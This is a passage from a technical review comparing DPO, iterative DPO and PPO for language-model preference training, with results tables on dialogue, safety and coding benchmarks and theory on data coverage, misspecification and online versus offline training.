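The dialogue test had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on the same data, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used Best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO because of the summarization results and because both methods optimize the same reward. DPO matched or beat Best-of-128. But Best-of-128 can diverge from its starting model by at most 3.86 nats, whereas PPO can go further, which could make its responses better or worse. The test therefore gives little evidence of how a well-trained PPO model would have performed.

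### Tuned PPO on dialogue and code, 2024

Xu and colleagues did train PPO on those dialogues, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In GPT-4's evaluation, PPO's response won 42% of comparisons, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. They also tested iterative DPO, which samples new responses from the latest model, labels them and trains on the new pairs.

The table also includes their results on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, and on two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. The dialogue score comes from a reward model not used in training.

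| Task | Model | Before training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward score | Llama 2, 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | Llama 2, 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems | Code Llama, 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | Code Llama, 34B | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | Code Llama, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

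PPO's answers on SafeRLHF were also much more helpful than those of either version of DPO.

The programming results are the closest parallel to PPO-GT. PPO's reward came directly from test cases. On APPS, a program scored 10 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. So PPO again had the true reward, and this time it won by a wide margin. On CodeContests, DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and after one pass over the data its model solved no problems and often wrote meaningless fragments.

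PPO needed careful tuning on coding problems. With a batch size of 64 and no advantage normalization, it cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalization brought the share back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the tuned version did no better than the starting model. In dialogue, the same changes made little difference, because PPO with small batches already scored 0.706.

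These changes might not have improved PPO-GT's results on film reviews. The 2023 team's version already used batches of 1,024 and normalized rewards. Updating the reference model would have changed the test, because the penalty would no longer have limited the distance from the original model, the quantity on the horizontal axis.

In a broader test, PPO's lead was much smaller. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points. The last column also covers factual knowledge and instruction following.

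| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Helpful and Harmless | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on coding with every dataset. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, and without that dataset it would be slightly behind DPO. On truthfulness, PPO scored lower with four of the five datasets. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train models on 14 datasets, the overall scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

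GPT-J, Llama 2 and Code Llama are old models, so these margins may not carry over to current systems.

### Fixed data against fresh data

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their training data and their use of a reward model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss throughout to isolate the effect of the data. The offline version trained on a fixed set of labeled pairs. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy and labeled them with a preference model fitted to that fixed set.

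The setup resembled the film-review benchmark, but an 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced the classifier for labeling the data and evaluating the results. The policies had 770 million parameters, making them nearly the same size as GPT-2-large. The team plotted win rate against KL divergence for Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations.

Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at a given divergence, and its peak was higher on all four tasks, though only slightly for harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena. Offline training had more chances to do well, because the team pooled offline runs over several learning rates, penalties and training lengths but used one group of settings for online training. Size alone therefore can't explain why a fixed dataset seemed sufficient for GPT-2-large on film reviews.

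Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause. They shuffled the data that the online version had trained on and gave it to the offline version, so that both had the same coverage. Offline training still improved very little, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Pairs generated by the final online policy did not help either, although that policy had a very high win rate. Offline training did improve when the pairs came from a distribution close to the starting model's. In most film-review experiments, the reference model generates the pairs.

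The offline policies identified the judge's preferred response in 60–70% of the fixed pairs. The online policies' accuracy stayed below 50%, yet they generated better responses, so accuracy on preference pairs is a poor predictor of how well a policy writes.

A second group, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), repeated the comparison with DPO's own loss in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a learned reward model and trained on the best and the worst. Both versions started from the same checkpoint with the same settings, and the team had spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was still 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant when the team used less preference data.

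The best and worst of 25 summaries usually differ more than the two summaries in a pair from the human data, so the online pairs were more extreme as well as newer. The result is still puzzling, because the reward model had learned from the same human labels as offline DPO, so its rankings could not add any information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

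### How one objective leads to different policies

Limited coverage is one possible cause. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach with exact optimization also minimizes DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimize DPO's loss are not solutions of RLHF. Their counterexample has three possible outputs and a single preference pair. It also applies to film reviews, for example when the reference model writes positive and negative reviews equally often and gibberish one time in a thousand, and the data only compare positive reviews with negative ones.

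| Policy | Positive | Negative | Gibberish | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 99.9% | almost 0 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 0.69 |
| Degenerate | 10% | almost 0 | 90% | almost 0 | 5.96 |

DPO's loss depends only on how much likelier positive reviews have become relative to negative ones, so it is equally low for both policies. PPO has some protection because it would sample the gibberish and subtract the KL penalty from its reward. But the degenerate policy would still be optimal for PPO if the learned reward model gave gibberish a reward 8.4β higher than a positive review, which is only 0.84 at β = 0.1.

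The safety experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO works substantially worse when the model and the preference data are mismatched. When they ran DPO on a model that had been trained on general instructions, 55.4% of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning that model on safe answers from the preference data before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Several rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers raised it to 99.9%.

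DPO can also go wrong with full coverage and unlimited, error-free labels. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) consider a policy that can't represent the optimum. DPO's formula assigns a reward function to each setting of the policy's weights. If the true reward is not among these functions, DPO settles on the closest one, and which one is closest depends on how often each kind of pair appears in the data.

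In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, here called good, ecstatic and negative reviews. The reference model writes each a third of the time. The network has a single weight θ, which multiplies the probability of good reviews by e^θ and that of ecstatic ones by e^(−θ) before rescaling, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. Almost all the pairs compare a good review with a negative one. To match those labels, DPO raises θ, which makes ecstatic reviews rarer. The table shows the result at β = 5, and what DPO would do if all three kinds of pair were equally common.

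| Policy | Good | Ecstatic | Negative | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs good against negative | 40.2% | 26.9% | 32.9% | 0.94 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 30.5% | 36.2% | 33.3% | 1.03 |
| Best this network can do | 29.7% | 37.1% | 33.2% | 1.04 |

DPO ends up worse than the model it started from when the data is lopsided, but comes close to the best available policy when the data is balanced. Pairs drawn at random from this reference model would be balanced, so the usual way of building film-review data would avoid most of the harm in this example. As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the fit is less restricted by what the policy can express. They report that it consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

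Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, work out who wins in each case. Their first set of results assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
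| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

Online DPO doesn't always match RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a case where only the policy is too weak and RLHF outperforms even online DPO with a specially designed sampling rule. When the policy and the reward model are too weak in the same way, RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both.

PPO-GT belongs in the exact-reward column, where DPO never wins. This fits the earlier conclusion that PPO-GT fell short on film reviews because of imperfect optimization.

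The last cause, which appears only when data is limited, is that the reward may be easier to learn than the policy it implies. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A reward model can learn to recognize success from a few successful routes, each preferred to any route that hits a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, while a policy must choose each word by taking into account how the summary is likely to end. Training a simple reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

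Shi and colleagues quantify this advantage when the reward depends on only k of d features. With n samples, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a suitable reward-learning method can achieve an error of roughly k·log(d)/n by exploiting this sparsity. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the first expression is about 14 times the second, ignoring constants that the theory does not specify.

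Swamy and colleagues also tested the idea by removing the difference in difficulty. They reduced the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO then raised the win rate by about 1% at most. In another test, the reward counted how many words of a summary matched a human-written one in order. Learning this reward means learning the reference summaries, and writing a good summary then only requires reproducing them. Online training brought no improvement there either. These tests support the explanation, although two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve.

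### Whether film reviews lack these conditions

DPO can learn offline from fixed pairs much more easily when the starting model already does the task well often, as with film reviews. If half of the reference model's reviews are positive, four continuations of a prefix include at least one positive review 94% of the time. On competition-level APPS problems, five attempts by the 34-billion-parameter starting model included a correct program only 3.9% of the time, and Xu and colleagues had to add solutions from the dataset where the model produced none.

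A positive review may also be nearly as easy to write as to recognize. Suppose that the classifier's score were a sum of scores w for single words, and that choosing a word didn't affect what the reference model wrote afterwards. The optimal policy would then be

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp( w(a)/β )

where s is the text so far and a is the next word. The policy would need the same list of word scores as the reward, and neither would be harder to learn. Real reviews are less simple, since a word like "although" changes what follows. But the hidden-state experiment came close to this picture, because 256 learned numbers were enough to match the reward of a DPO checkpoint with 774 million trained parameters.

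In the 2019 sentiment experiments, fixed and fresh human labels worked equally well. That result fits this account but supports it only weakly, because PPO trained the policy in both versions.

According to Swamy and colleagues, an easily learned reward favors online training unless the policy is equally easy to learn, so such a reward is not enough by itself to make offline training competitive. Online training stopped helping on a task with two-word outputs, but the film review continuations in these experiments run from 24 tokens to several hundred, so their length does not make them comparable to that task.

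Using pairs from the reference model doesn't remove the online advantage either. Swamy and colleagues repeated their experiment with summaries from the starting model only, which is also where the pairs in most film-review data come from. One round of online DPO from the starting model only matched offline DPO, but a round that began from the offline DPO policy still improved it. The useful new data came from a policy that had already moved away from the starting model, and film-review policies often move by many nats.

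The sentiment experiments contain a counterexample. The Best-of-N imitator vBoN, which trains on its own samples, accounted for more of the Pareto front than DPO did on both measures. Although vBoN also had more information from the classifier, its result shows that on-policy training can work well on this task.

None of the film-review experiments described so far compares online and offline DPO with the same loss, starting model and labels. On-policy training plausibly helps less with short sentiment continuations than with code or summaries, but the evidence is indirect. Even if it does help less, an easy task with good coverage would explain only DPO catching up with an on-policy method, not overtaking one that trains on the true reward.
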